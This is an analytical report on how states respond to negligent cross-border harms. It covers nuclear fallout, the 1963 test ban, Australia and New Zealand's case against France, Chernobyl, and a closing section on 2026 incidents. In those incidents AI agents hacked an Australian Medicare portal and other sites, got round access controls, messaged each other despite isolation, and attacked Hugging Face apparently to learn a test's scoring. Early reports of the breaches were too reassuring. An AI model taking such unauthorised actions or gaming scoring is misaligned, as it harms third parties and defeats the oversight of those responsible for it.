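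Strontium-90 caused particular alarm. It has a half-life of about 29 years and behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows' milk to children's bones. In St Louis, Missouri, scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth in 1958. They eventually collected about 300,000 and showed that the teeth of children born later in the 1950s contained more strontium-90. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, presented the United Nations with a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Atomic Energy Commission officials replied that the risk was tiny compared with others that people accept every day.

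Both sides had a point. At its peak in 1963, fallout gave the average person roughly 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year, about a twentieth of what people receive from natural sources. If the risk of a fatal cancer rises in proportion to the dose, at about 5% per 1,000 millisieverts, that means a 5-in-a-million chance for each person. With 3.2 billion people in the world, it also means about 16,000 deaths from a single year's dose. Some 85% of the world's people lived outside the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. (The proportional rule is still uncertain at doses this low, and nobody could ever have named one of the 16,000.)

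Public alarm helped persuade the three nuclear powers to stop testing in November 1958, but France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. The following month it set off the largest bomb ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States followed with a large series of tests in 1962.

Negotiators had meanwhile failed to agree on a complete ban. Small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil. By early 1963 they were asking for seven inspections a year, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering two or three. Explosions in the air, under water and in space were easier to detect from a distance, so the two sides settled for banning those. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It allowed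 underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

Fallout was only one of the superpowers' reasons for signing the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and President Kennedy worried that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A treaty open to all would make it harder for another country to develop a bomb. Khrushchev had quarrelled with China and wanted better relations with the West. The superpowers also gave up little by signing, since they could still test underground. The United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after it signed.

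More than a hundred governments signed, including Japan's. China called the treaty a fraud designed to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. During the Moscow talks Kennedy had asked his negotiator to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. France also refused to sign, because President de Gaulle wanted a bomb of his own and would not let the countries that already had one tell him when to stop. States trying to catch up may see a treaty between the leaders quite differently from the leaders themselves.

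### Australia and New Zealand against France

France needed a new test site after Algeria became independent in 1962, and in 1966 it began exploding bombs above Mururoa and a neighbouring atoll in French Polynesia. It already had some experience of testing underground, from Algeria. Australia and New Zealand were thousands of miles away, and whether they were downwind depended on the height of the debris and the season. Both were formally allied to France through SEATO, the South-East Asian defence pact, although France had largely stopped taking part in it.

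Both countries had supported British tests in their region in the 1950s. Australia let Britain explode twelve atomic bombs on its territory, and New Zealand sent two frigates to help with the hydrogen bomb tests in 1957. By the early 1970s, however, the public knew much more about fallout and most of the world had signed the 1963 treaty. Late in 1972, voters in both countries elected Labour governments, which decided that diplomatic protests were no longer enough.

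On 9 May 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states. They asked it to declare further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific unlawful. This report discusses the relevant legal duty, not to let activities on one's own territory seriously harm others, under the AI breaches of 2026. France said that the court had no jurisdiction over its national defence and refused to appear. It had pointed out in a note to the Australian government that Australia's own radiation advisers had repeatedly found no danger to public health. Those findings were awkward for Australia, though people exposed to even a small dose without their consent still have a grievance.

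On 22 June the court voted by eight to six for an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries until the case was decided. France tested anyway. New Zealand's prime minister, Norman Kirk, sent the frigate *Otago* to wait outside French territorial waters with a cabinet minister on board, to attract press coverage around the world. An Australian naval tanker refuelled it. The *Otago*'s crew saw the first explosion in July, and the crew of a second frigate, the *Canterbury*, which relieved it, saw the next. Neither ship tried to stop the tests by force. In Australia, trade unions refused to handle French ships, aircraft and mail.

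Valéry Giscard d'Estaing became president of France in May 1974. On 8 June his office announced that France would be able to move to underground testing once that summer's tests were over, and he and his ministers repeated this publicly over the following months. France carried out its last atmospheric test in September.

On 20 December the court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements legally bound France, even though France had made them to the world at large and nobody had promised anything in return. It reasoned that Australia and New Zealand had wanted the tests to end, so the dispute no longer had any object and the court did not need to rule on whether the tests had been lawful. Four of the dissenting judges protested that the two countries had asked for a ruling on the law, which a promise from France did not supply. France went on testing underground at Mururoa and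 its neighbour until 1996, with a pause in the early 1990s.

### Why no ally changed sides

The five questions for each case help explain why all this opposition stayed inside the Western camp. Governments saw a danger, and even those that thought it small had read the measurements and had to answer to worried voters. Walt's theory therefore applies, but a 5-in-a-million risk of cancer was a minor threat compared with a Soviet army or a nuclear war.

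Switching sides would not have reduced the fallout either. A Japanese government that left the American alliance over fallout would have been turning towards the Soviet Union, which was testing just as heavily, and more heavily in 1961. Strontium-90 in Japanese milk came from both countries' tests. The theory can explain why Japan stayed in the alliance without treating negligence as a special case, since both camps were equally careless and only one seemed likely to invade. It would have faced a sharper test if the Soviet Union had permanently stopped testing in 1958 and offered friendship to any country that objected to fallout.

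Allies and rivals responded differently to nuclear tests. Communist governments loudly denounced American tests while the Soviet Union carried out its own. Allied governments complained less than their citizens did. Countries with weaker ties to the tester sometimes went furthest. Nigeria broke off diplomatic relations with France in January 1961 after the third French test in the Sahara, and Peru did so in 1973 over the tests at Mururoa. Australia and New Zealand took France to court instead. New Zealand was friendly with both Britain and France, but it sent frigates to assist British tests and, sixteen years later, to protest against French ones. This suggests that governments judged fallout partly by which country caused it, although the science had also advanced and a test ban treaty had been signed in between.

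Opponents of the tests used petitions, lawsuits, boycotts and a treaty. The union boycotts and the frigates New Zealand sent to the test area come close to soft balancing, but their purpose was to end French atmospheric testing, not to weaken France. Most of the opposition fits Wallander and Keohane's distinction between threats and risks well. States treated fallout as a danger without hostile intent that could be managed with rules, and they wanted the governments doing the testing to sign those rules.

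Japan had much to lose by complaining because it could not easily defend itself, while India had little to lose. New Zealand was in between. It did not need French protection, but it needed to sell butter to the European Community, which Britain had just joined, and France had a say in how much butter the Community admitted. Kirk's decision to send frigates is therefore better evidence of real concern than Nehru's speech. Okazaki's promise to cooperate is weak evidence of whether he was afraid.

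The testing states did change their conduct, though it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. American officials had talked about limiting tests since the *Lucky Dragon* incident, and public pressure in the United States and abroad kept the issue on the agenda through nine years of failed negotiation. But the treaty came only after the Cuban crisis, when both superpowers could do without the tests it banned. France gave way within a year of the court's interim order, much sooner than the superpowers had. A new president and progress on underground testing made the change easier. He announced it within two weeks of taking office, which suggests that preparations were already under way and that foreign pressure may have brought the date forward more than it changed the decision.

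### The weapons that stayed

Countries stopped most of the fallout but never put nuclear weapons under international control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals for such control that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. The best known are the American Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed the technology to an international organisation with a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first, and the plan failed. One lesson the paper draws from other researchers is that rivals will not regard a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

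Securitisation means persuading people that something threatens their survival and so justifies measures outside normal politics. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver added the idea of macrosecuritisation, the same process on a scale larger than single states. Macrosecuritising nuclear weapons would mean getting the great powers to treat them as a danger to humanity, rather than a danger from Russians or Americans, and to act accordingly. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024), there have been many attempts to do this and none has succeeded.

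Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wrote his dissertation on these failures. In the abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argues that no world authority can speak for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. They may cooperate if they see a threat to humankind, but if each sees a threat to its own nation, "fear of 'the Other'" outweighs fear of the common danger. Sears argues that which view they take depends on how stable the distribution of power is, what influential groups at home want, and what leaders believe about the threat. He applied this argument to atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention and AI.

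Matthew Rendall, whose work with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung on AI races appeared earlier, builds on Sears in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026). He asks how a technology that could destroy civilisation gets adopted and then becomes too hard to remove. His summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

At the start, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of the bomb, but Harry Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects and has become entrenched by the time they know more.

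The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but would make one far worse. Rendall calls the result a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which rare disasters get less attention than they deserve. Suppose deterrence has a 1% chance of failing in any year. A leader with a four-year term faces a risk of about 4%, and may reasonably hope to leave office before anything happens. Over a century the risk is 63%, and over three centuries it is 95%. Rendall's *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because each generation enjoys the benefit and passes most of the danger on to later ones. Other countries also bear a good share of the danger.

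This does not require people to be cynical. Rendall cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought they had a sizable chance of dying in a nuclear war, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. Research by Howard Schuman and colleagues in 1986 suggested that this was because people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

His conclusion that catastrophe is inevitable depends on the yearly risk not shrinking towards zero. If the risk started at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 18%. There are some grounds for hope. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that test bans and non-proliferation rules followed the failure of the Baruch Plan, and that Cold War protocols and shared safety technologies made accidental or unauthorised use less likely. But nobody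 has shown that the risk is falling steadily, let alone that it will keep falling for centuries. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that the liberal international order has prioritised maintaining the nuclear order over removing the threat.

### How far the test ban contradicts Sears and Rendall

The 1963 treaty appears to be a counterexample to Sears, since two bitter rivals agreed to limit a danger to everybody within a year of nearly going to war. In *Nathan Sears* (2023), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield takes from Sears's dissertation a list of great-power agreements and failures, which does not mention the treaty. The list classes nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as dangers that the great powers came to treat as existential, and atomic control, climate change and AI as dangers that they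 did not. Belfield questions parts of this sorting. The Soviet Union cheated on the biological weapons treaty and built the largest bioweapons programme in history, and he thinks the control of anti-missile defences was an excellent example of great-power cooperation.

Sears's three conditions fit the test ban rather well. In 1946 one country had the bomb and another was rushing to get it, while by 1963 both had hydrogen bombs and neither could expect a lasting monopoly. A large public movement wanted the tests stopped, and the leaders had just had a bad fright. But the treaty counts against any strong claim that great powers must put humanity before the nation to cooperate. Kennedy and Khrushchev each had national reasons to sign, including keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. Fear of "the Other" can help two rivals reach an agreement if they fear the same third party.

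Rendall's argument holds up even better here, because fallout lacked most of the features he blames for inaction. It came down every year, scientists could measure it in milk and teeth, and worried parents had something definite to demand. Atmospheric testing was also much less entrenched than the bomb, since a government could move its tests underground and keep its whole arsenal. As his account would lead one to expect, states dealt with the fallout and left the weapons alone. By the mid-1980s there were about twice as many warheads as in 1963.

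Rendall thinks AI could become locked in the same way. He doubts that developers would learn to give superintelligence the right goals all at once, or that the problem would stay solved, though many people expect the danger to pass once they have learned. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the last, except the top one, which blows up and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. One more rung may always look worth the risk to a climber who cares mainly about the next few years. Climbing the early rungs does bystanders no harm comparable to nuclear fallout, which they could object to from the first test that reached them.

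## Chernobyl and the unsafe reactors that stayed open

A superpower was responsible for the Chernobyl accident, which is a clearer case of negligence than the weapons tests because nobody meant to release any radiation. Nobody warned the people downwind, so they had no chance to object beforehand.

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine blew up during an experiment to find out how long the plant could keep producing electricity after a power cut. Linda Malone recounts in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987) that the operators had switched off the emergency cooling, pulled out all but a few of the control rods and bypassed the automatic shutdown. The reactor had no containment structure to hold in the radiation.

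The reactor also had a fault that the operators did not properly understand. Its control rods had graphite tips, which could briefly speed up the reaction when the rods went in, so the attempt to shut the reactor down probably helped to destroy it. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect in 1983 while starting up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had corrected it. The operators were negligent, but the officials who knew about the rods and left them in use were closer to reckless.

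### How other countries found out

On the morning of Monday, 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km from Chernobyl, walked past a radiation detector and set off the alarm. The managers could not find a leak and sent about 800 people away from the plant, according to the Kyiv Post. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection received reports of high readings at around 10 a.m., according to its account of the response, *Chernobyl* (1986). Weather analyses suggested that the radiation had come from the east. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident.

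That evening, almost three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency Tass announced that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl and that the government was helping those affected. The text, as UPI (1986) carried it, did not give the date of the accident or any radiation figures.

The delay mattered because radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, and iodine tablets work best if people take them before the cloud arrives or within a few hours. Poland was a Soviet ally but got no earlier warning than Sweden. Polish scientists detected the radiation themselves, and over the next few days health workers gave iodine to more than 10 million children.

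The Soviet Union's own people suffered most. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, 2006) reports 31 deaths from the accident, about 140 cases of radiation sickness and more than 100,000 people evacuated in the first weeks. It also reports a significant rise in thyroid cancer among people exposed as children. Twenty years later, some five million people still lived in contaminated areas of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia, and estimates of the total cost had reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

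Abroad, the harm was widespread but mostly slight. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected governments, found that more than 200,000 square kilometres of Europe had received significant amounts of radioactive caesium, a little under 30% of it outside those three countries. The Swedish institute's very tentative estimate of the total dose to Sweden was 10,000 person-sieverts. That averages about 1.2 millisieverts for each of 8.4 million people, roughly twelve times the average person's dose from weapons fallout in its worst year. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the total would cause about 500 deaths over several decades, too few to detect among ordinary cancers.

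Farmers noticed their losses at once. According to Malone, Italian farmers claimed to be losing $3.3 million a day in May, and the West German government thought its damages might run into billions. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and did not lift the last restrictions until 2012.

### No alliance and no lawsuit

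NATO's members were already allied against the Soviet Union, and their armies could do nothing about caesium in the grass, so the neutral countries' responses are more informative. Sweden and Finland were among the first places the cloud reached. Either could have responded by moving closer to NATO, but neither tried to join. Their move into NATO, one of Walt's own examples, began only after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The comparison is rough because much else had changed by then, including the end of the Soviet Union, but it fits what Walt's theory would predict if states see negligence as hardly a threat and aggression as a major one.

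The European Parliament called on the Soviet Union to compensate Western European farmers, West Germany demanded damages, and the state of Oregon announced that it would bill Moscow $73,000 for testing its air, water and vegetables. No government appears to have brought a formal legal claim.

Countries affected by Chernobyl's fallout could argue that a state can be responsible for cross-border damage without any wrongful intent, a principle explained in Van Dyke (2006), *Liability and Compensation for Harm Caused by Nuclear Activities*. But no court could hear the case without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union had not joined any treaty on liability for nuclear accidents. Malone called enforcement "virtually impossible". Experts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought the Kremlin might pay something to improve its image,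 but it did not. Moscow had eventually paid C$3 million after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, but in that case a treaty on space objects made it liable.

Some governments also had reasons not to seek compensation. Britain's agriculture minister said his government was considering a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might use it as a precedent to sue Britain over acid rain. Governments with their own AI companies might be just as wary of establishing who pays for an accident.

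The victims or their own governments therefore paid for the damage. About 300,000 people in Germany claimed compensation from the German state, according to *Nuclear Accidents*, a chapter by the lawyer Norbert Pelzer. He adds that governments have since avoided treaties that would make states liable for nuclear damage. The existing treaties make the company running the plant liable.

### Rules that rely on goodwill

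Governments were much quicker to agree on rules. On 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that may affect them, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help. The first was in force by the end of October. Some of the work had been done after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when several countries proposed a binding treaty. Experts expected a treaty to take too long, so they wrote voluntary guidelines first.

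Pelzer, who also contributed to the 2006 volume by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and International Atomic Energy Agency, points out a serious gap in the notification convention. The convention applies only if a release could affect safety in another country, and the country that had the accident decides whether it could. In 1986 the Soviet Union claimed that the release would not harm other countries. Pelzer thinks it would probably not have notified them even if the convention had been in force, and that this would have been within its rights.

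A minor incident in 2017 suggests he was right to worry. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia denied that any of its plants had leaked. The amounts reaching other countries were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to report the release.

Rules for preventing accidents took longer to negotiate than rules for reporting them. A nuclear plant stays in one country, unlike an aircraft or a ship, and governments had treated its safety as their own business. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994. It requires each member to have an independent regulator and to improve its older plants as far as reasonably practicable. A member that cannot make a plant safe enough should plan to close it, but the timing may take account of the country's need for electricity.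 Every three years, each member reports on its own performance, and the others send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no compulsory inspections or penalties. Lawyers call it an incentive convention because it relies on members wanting to improve and to avoid looking bad in front of their peers.

Powerful members have been content with this. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Switzerland proposed an amendment to tighten the convention's rules on preventing releases of radiation. The United States and other members objected, and in 2015 the members settled for a declaration with no legal force.

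### Paying for closures

Dozens of old Soviet-designed reactors were still running, many in countries that had just left the Soviet bloc and were short of money and electricity. At their Munich summit in July 1992, the G7 countries backed a programme to make the reactors safer. The Independent reported that officials complained national self-interest had got in the way. One official wanted a common fund for places "where no one wants to go", such as Kozloduy in Bulgaria.

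In 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set up the Nuclear Safety Account at the G7's request. Down To Earth's *Account approved* (1993) put its planned size at $700 million. That looks optimistic. According to CORDIS, the European Community's research information service, the largest single contribution was 20 million ecus (about $23 million) from the Community. This was roughly a thirtieth of the planned total.

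The account paid for urgent repairs in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Russia, and donors tried to get reactors closed in return. Bulgaria accepted a grant and agreed to shut the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy by the end of 1998 if it had enough power from other sources, but it was still running all four in 2001.

Chernobyl itself also stayed open. Ukraine's parliament had voted to close the three surviving reactors, one of which shut after a fire in 1991, but changed its mind in 1993 because the country needed the electricity. In December 1995 Ukraine signed an agreement with the G7 and the European Commission to close the plant by 2000, in exchange for a package of about $2.3 billion, mostly in loans. President Leonid Kuchma warned several times that the date would slip unless the West helped to pay for two replacement reactors. The last Chernobyl reactor shut on 15 December 2000, more than fourteen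 years after the explosion next door. (A careless neighbour who wants money has a reason not to become careful too cheaply.)

The prospect of joining the European Union did more than grants to get reactors closed. The EU made the closure of eight reactors a condition of entry for Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia, because it judged that bringing them up to Western standards would cost too much. All eight shut between 2002 and 2009. Bulgaria closed the last two of its four on 31 December 2006 and joined the EU the next day. Lithuania, which joined in 2004, gave up its Ignalina plant, which produced more than two-thirds of its electricity. About nine in ten voters in a 2008 referendum wanted to keep Ignalina open for longer, but turnout was too low for the result to count and the plant closed on schedule.

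The European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016) put EU support for decommissioning the reactors at €3.8 billion by 2020, or about €475 million per reactor. Dismantling the plants would cost at least €5.7 billion, or twice that with permanent disposal of the waste. The auditors also found that the funding gave the three countries too little incentive to finish on time or cheaply.

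### Why the remedy suited weak states

This history is only partly encouraging for anyone worried about a careless superpower. Other countries responded to negligence with treaties, engineers and money, and many dangerous reactors closed, but only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. While it was a superpower, it accepted a weak duty to report accidents, paid no compensation abroad and closed none of its reactors in exchange for foreign money or membership in an international organization. Between 1987 and 1995, the governments in charge had changed much more than the reactors. The closures took place in countries that wanted to join the European Union or badly needed a loan.

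Russia is the best comparison, since it inherited eleven Chernobyl-type reactors. It accepted foreign help to improve them, but it was not seeking EU membership and never agreed to a deal like Ukraine's. Several of the reactors are still running in 2026.

A country leading in AI would be in a stronger position to refuse than Russia was. The United States is richer than any country that might offer to pay it, it already belongs to the international organisations it wants to be in, and many of the countries at risk depend on it for software or defence. If its government believed that superintelligence was worth trillions of dollars, €475 million to close a laboratory would not be a serious offer. Other governments do have some things American companies want, including access to their markets.

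### The five questions

Few governments worried much about Soviet reactors until the danger reached them in April 1986. The case is therefore good evidence of how states respond to a disaster, but poor evidence of whether they would act on a forecast of one, as they would have to with superintelligence.

The Soviet Union's rivals complained more loudly than its allies. West Germany demanded money, while Poland's government handed out iodine and avoided blaming Moscow, which had troops stationed in Poland. Criticizing Moscow would have been risky for Poland, so its silence is weak evidence of how worried it was. Sweden and West Germany could complain at little risk. They did complain but did not sue, which suggests that they thought a claim hopeless or unwise rather than that they were afraid to make one.

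Other governments responded with conventions, technical help, payment and conditions for joining the EU. These measures are close to what Wallander and Keohane would expect for a risk without hostile intent, and most of them needed the cooperation of the country with the reactors. The EU's condition was the most forceful measure, but even that only withheld a benefit.

Within a few years of the accident, Soviet engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, using more highly enriched fuel to make them more stable and making the control rods work faster. The Soviets had reason enough to do this after their own disaster, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, called for an international safety regime. Foreign pressure mattered much more for the later closures, which Lithuania and Bulgaria would probably not have chosen on their own.

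### Learning from an accident

The engineers could make those changes because they had survived, along with most of the records and fourteen other reactors of the same type. Even so, they took years to explain the accident correctly. In August 1986 Soviet scientists gave the IAEA an unusually frank account that still put nearly all the blame on the operators. The agency's advisers largely accepted this, and did not publish a revised report giving more weight to the reactor's design until 1992.

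Suppose a hypothetical technology has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and that people learn enough from the first accident to cut this to 0.5%. Over fifty years they can expect about 1.1 accidents, compared with 2.5 if they learn nothing. Learning prevents more than half of the expected accidents, but it cannot prevent the first, which has a 92% chance of happening within the fifty years. If the first accident kills everyone, as a worst-case loss of control over AI might, nobody will be left to learn from it.

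They would have to learn from smaller accidents instead, which help only if somebody passes on the lessons. In 1975, part of the core melted in a Chernobyl-type reactor near Leningrad, with some of the warning signs later seen at Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities kept the accident secret, and the operators at Chernobyl never got a proper account of it.

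## AI agents that broke into other people's systems in 2026

In several smaller accidents in 2026, AI companies' agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) broke into other people's computers, which the companies had not asked them to do. In the best-documented case, the victim was the government of Australia, one of America's closest allies.

### The Medicare breach

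In June 2026 the American company OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was training an experimental agent not intended for release. One of its tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's later explanation. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it had difficulty getting them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the portal had refused the agent certain information and that the agent had decided to "scale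 the fence".

The harm was slight. The portal held statistics about groups of people, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Australia has had far worse data breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists several, including a 2022 hack of the health insurer Medibank that exposed the details of about 9.7 million people.

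Australian officials were particularly angry about the delay. The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not notice the breach for the first 53 days. The company found it on 11 August while reviewing its models' past activity, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). OpenAI then took 30 days to tell Australia, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

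The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs those days from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the problem on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear of it for another four days.

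Some early statements about the breach were too reassuring. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had obtained credentials, but its public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Marles said OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian government sites, and these visits appeared "entirely normal". The company's statement, however, describes an agent obtaining internal logs and settings from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, and failed attempts to get round access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

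Australia's own systems never detected the OpenAI agent, and the country might never have found out about it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered an investigation into why the systems had missed it. Fallout from Chernobyl, by contrast, set off an alarm in Sweden within three days of the accident.

### Breaches elsewhere

In the largest known incident, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring system worked. This time the victim noticed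 first, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic, another leading American developer, disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told Australian legislators that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found nothing similar on Australian sites. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI agents had probed some United States government websites.

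These numbers are hard to interpret because a company that discloses many incidents may simply have looked harder than its rivals. OpenAI, for example, found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents described here all happened during training or testing, so rules that apply only to products on sale would not have covered them. The incidents fall short of loss of control, because the developers could stop the agents. But developers can stop only behaviour they have noticed, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice what had happened at Medicare.

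### How Australia responded

Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern", and his government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, described "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task" and did not mention the United States.

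OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). He said that an alarm now sounds if a model uses the internet unexpectedly during testing, and that this had allowed OpenAI to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents, and admitted that for now they could decide for themselves whether to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

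On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish its findings. It plans a regulator with the power to fine AI companies. Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026) sets out six duties for developers:

- protect models during development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluations
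- report incidents quickly
- publish their safety frameworks
- keep up with standards as these change

Australia's plan to require AI incident reporting was still unsettled in December 2026. The recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) was only that the government "consider" making reporting mandatory. Albanese went further and said that national standards, due by the end of 2026, would require companies to notify the government properly. In September a minister had hoped to introduce legislation before the end of the year, but by December the government planned to introduce it in 2027. It had not announced the size of the fines or the deadline for reporting.

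OpenAI will probably escape punishment. Marles said in September that the breach "definitely does raise questions" about whether the company had broken the law, and the Associated Press later reported that it was still unclear whether it had. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The Australian government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know their system was dangerous. Such an offence could punish negligence as well as recklessness.

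A duty to report accidents is only useful if companies would rather report than stay silent. Suppose reporting an accident costs a company $20 million in lost business, and an accident it hides has a 5% chance of coming out anyway, which would cost it the same $20 million plus a fine. The fine would have to exceed $380 million before reporting became cheaper. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, which would help, but better detection would help more. If government agencies could raise the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough.

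### A friend's accident and a rival's hack

Australia has a lot of experience responding to deliberate hacking. In July 2021 it joined the United States and other allies in blaming China's Ministry of State Security for exploiting weaknesses in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Australia blamed the Medibank hack on a Russian citizen, Aleksandr Ermakov, but did not say that he was working for his government.

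| | OpenAI and Medicare, 2026 | Microsoft Exchange, 2021 | Medibank, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom Australia blamed | An American company | A Chinese ministry | A Russian citizen |
| Harm | An agent read internal files and grouped statistics | Hackers exposed thousands of networks worldwide | Hackers stole data on about 9.7 million people |
| Words | "Unacceptable" | "Serious concerns" | A promise to "hunt down the scumbags" |
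| Measures | A review and plans for a regulator | A joint public statement | Financial sanctions and a travel ban, in 2024 |

Australia's language about China was, if anything, milder than its language about OpenAI, and it imposed no sanctions over the Microsoft Exchange hack. It had been even more cautious after its parliament was hacked in 2019. Reuters reported that Australian intelligence blamed China but advised keeping this secret to protect trade. A government's choice of words may therefore depend more on the consequences of speaking than on how threatened it feels.

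Australia responded to the Chinese hack by standing with its allies, and it has kept preparing for more. On 27 October 2026 its cyber security agency warned that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea were targeting Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). By contrast, the government expected OpenAI to answer questions, accept inspections and report its own mistakes, which no government would ask of a hostile intelligence service. Australia also had practical reasons to treat OpenAI differently, because the company wants to do business there and will have to obey Australian law.

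### When a state is responsible for a company's accident

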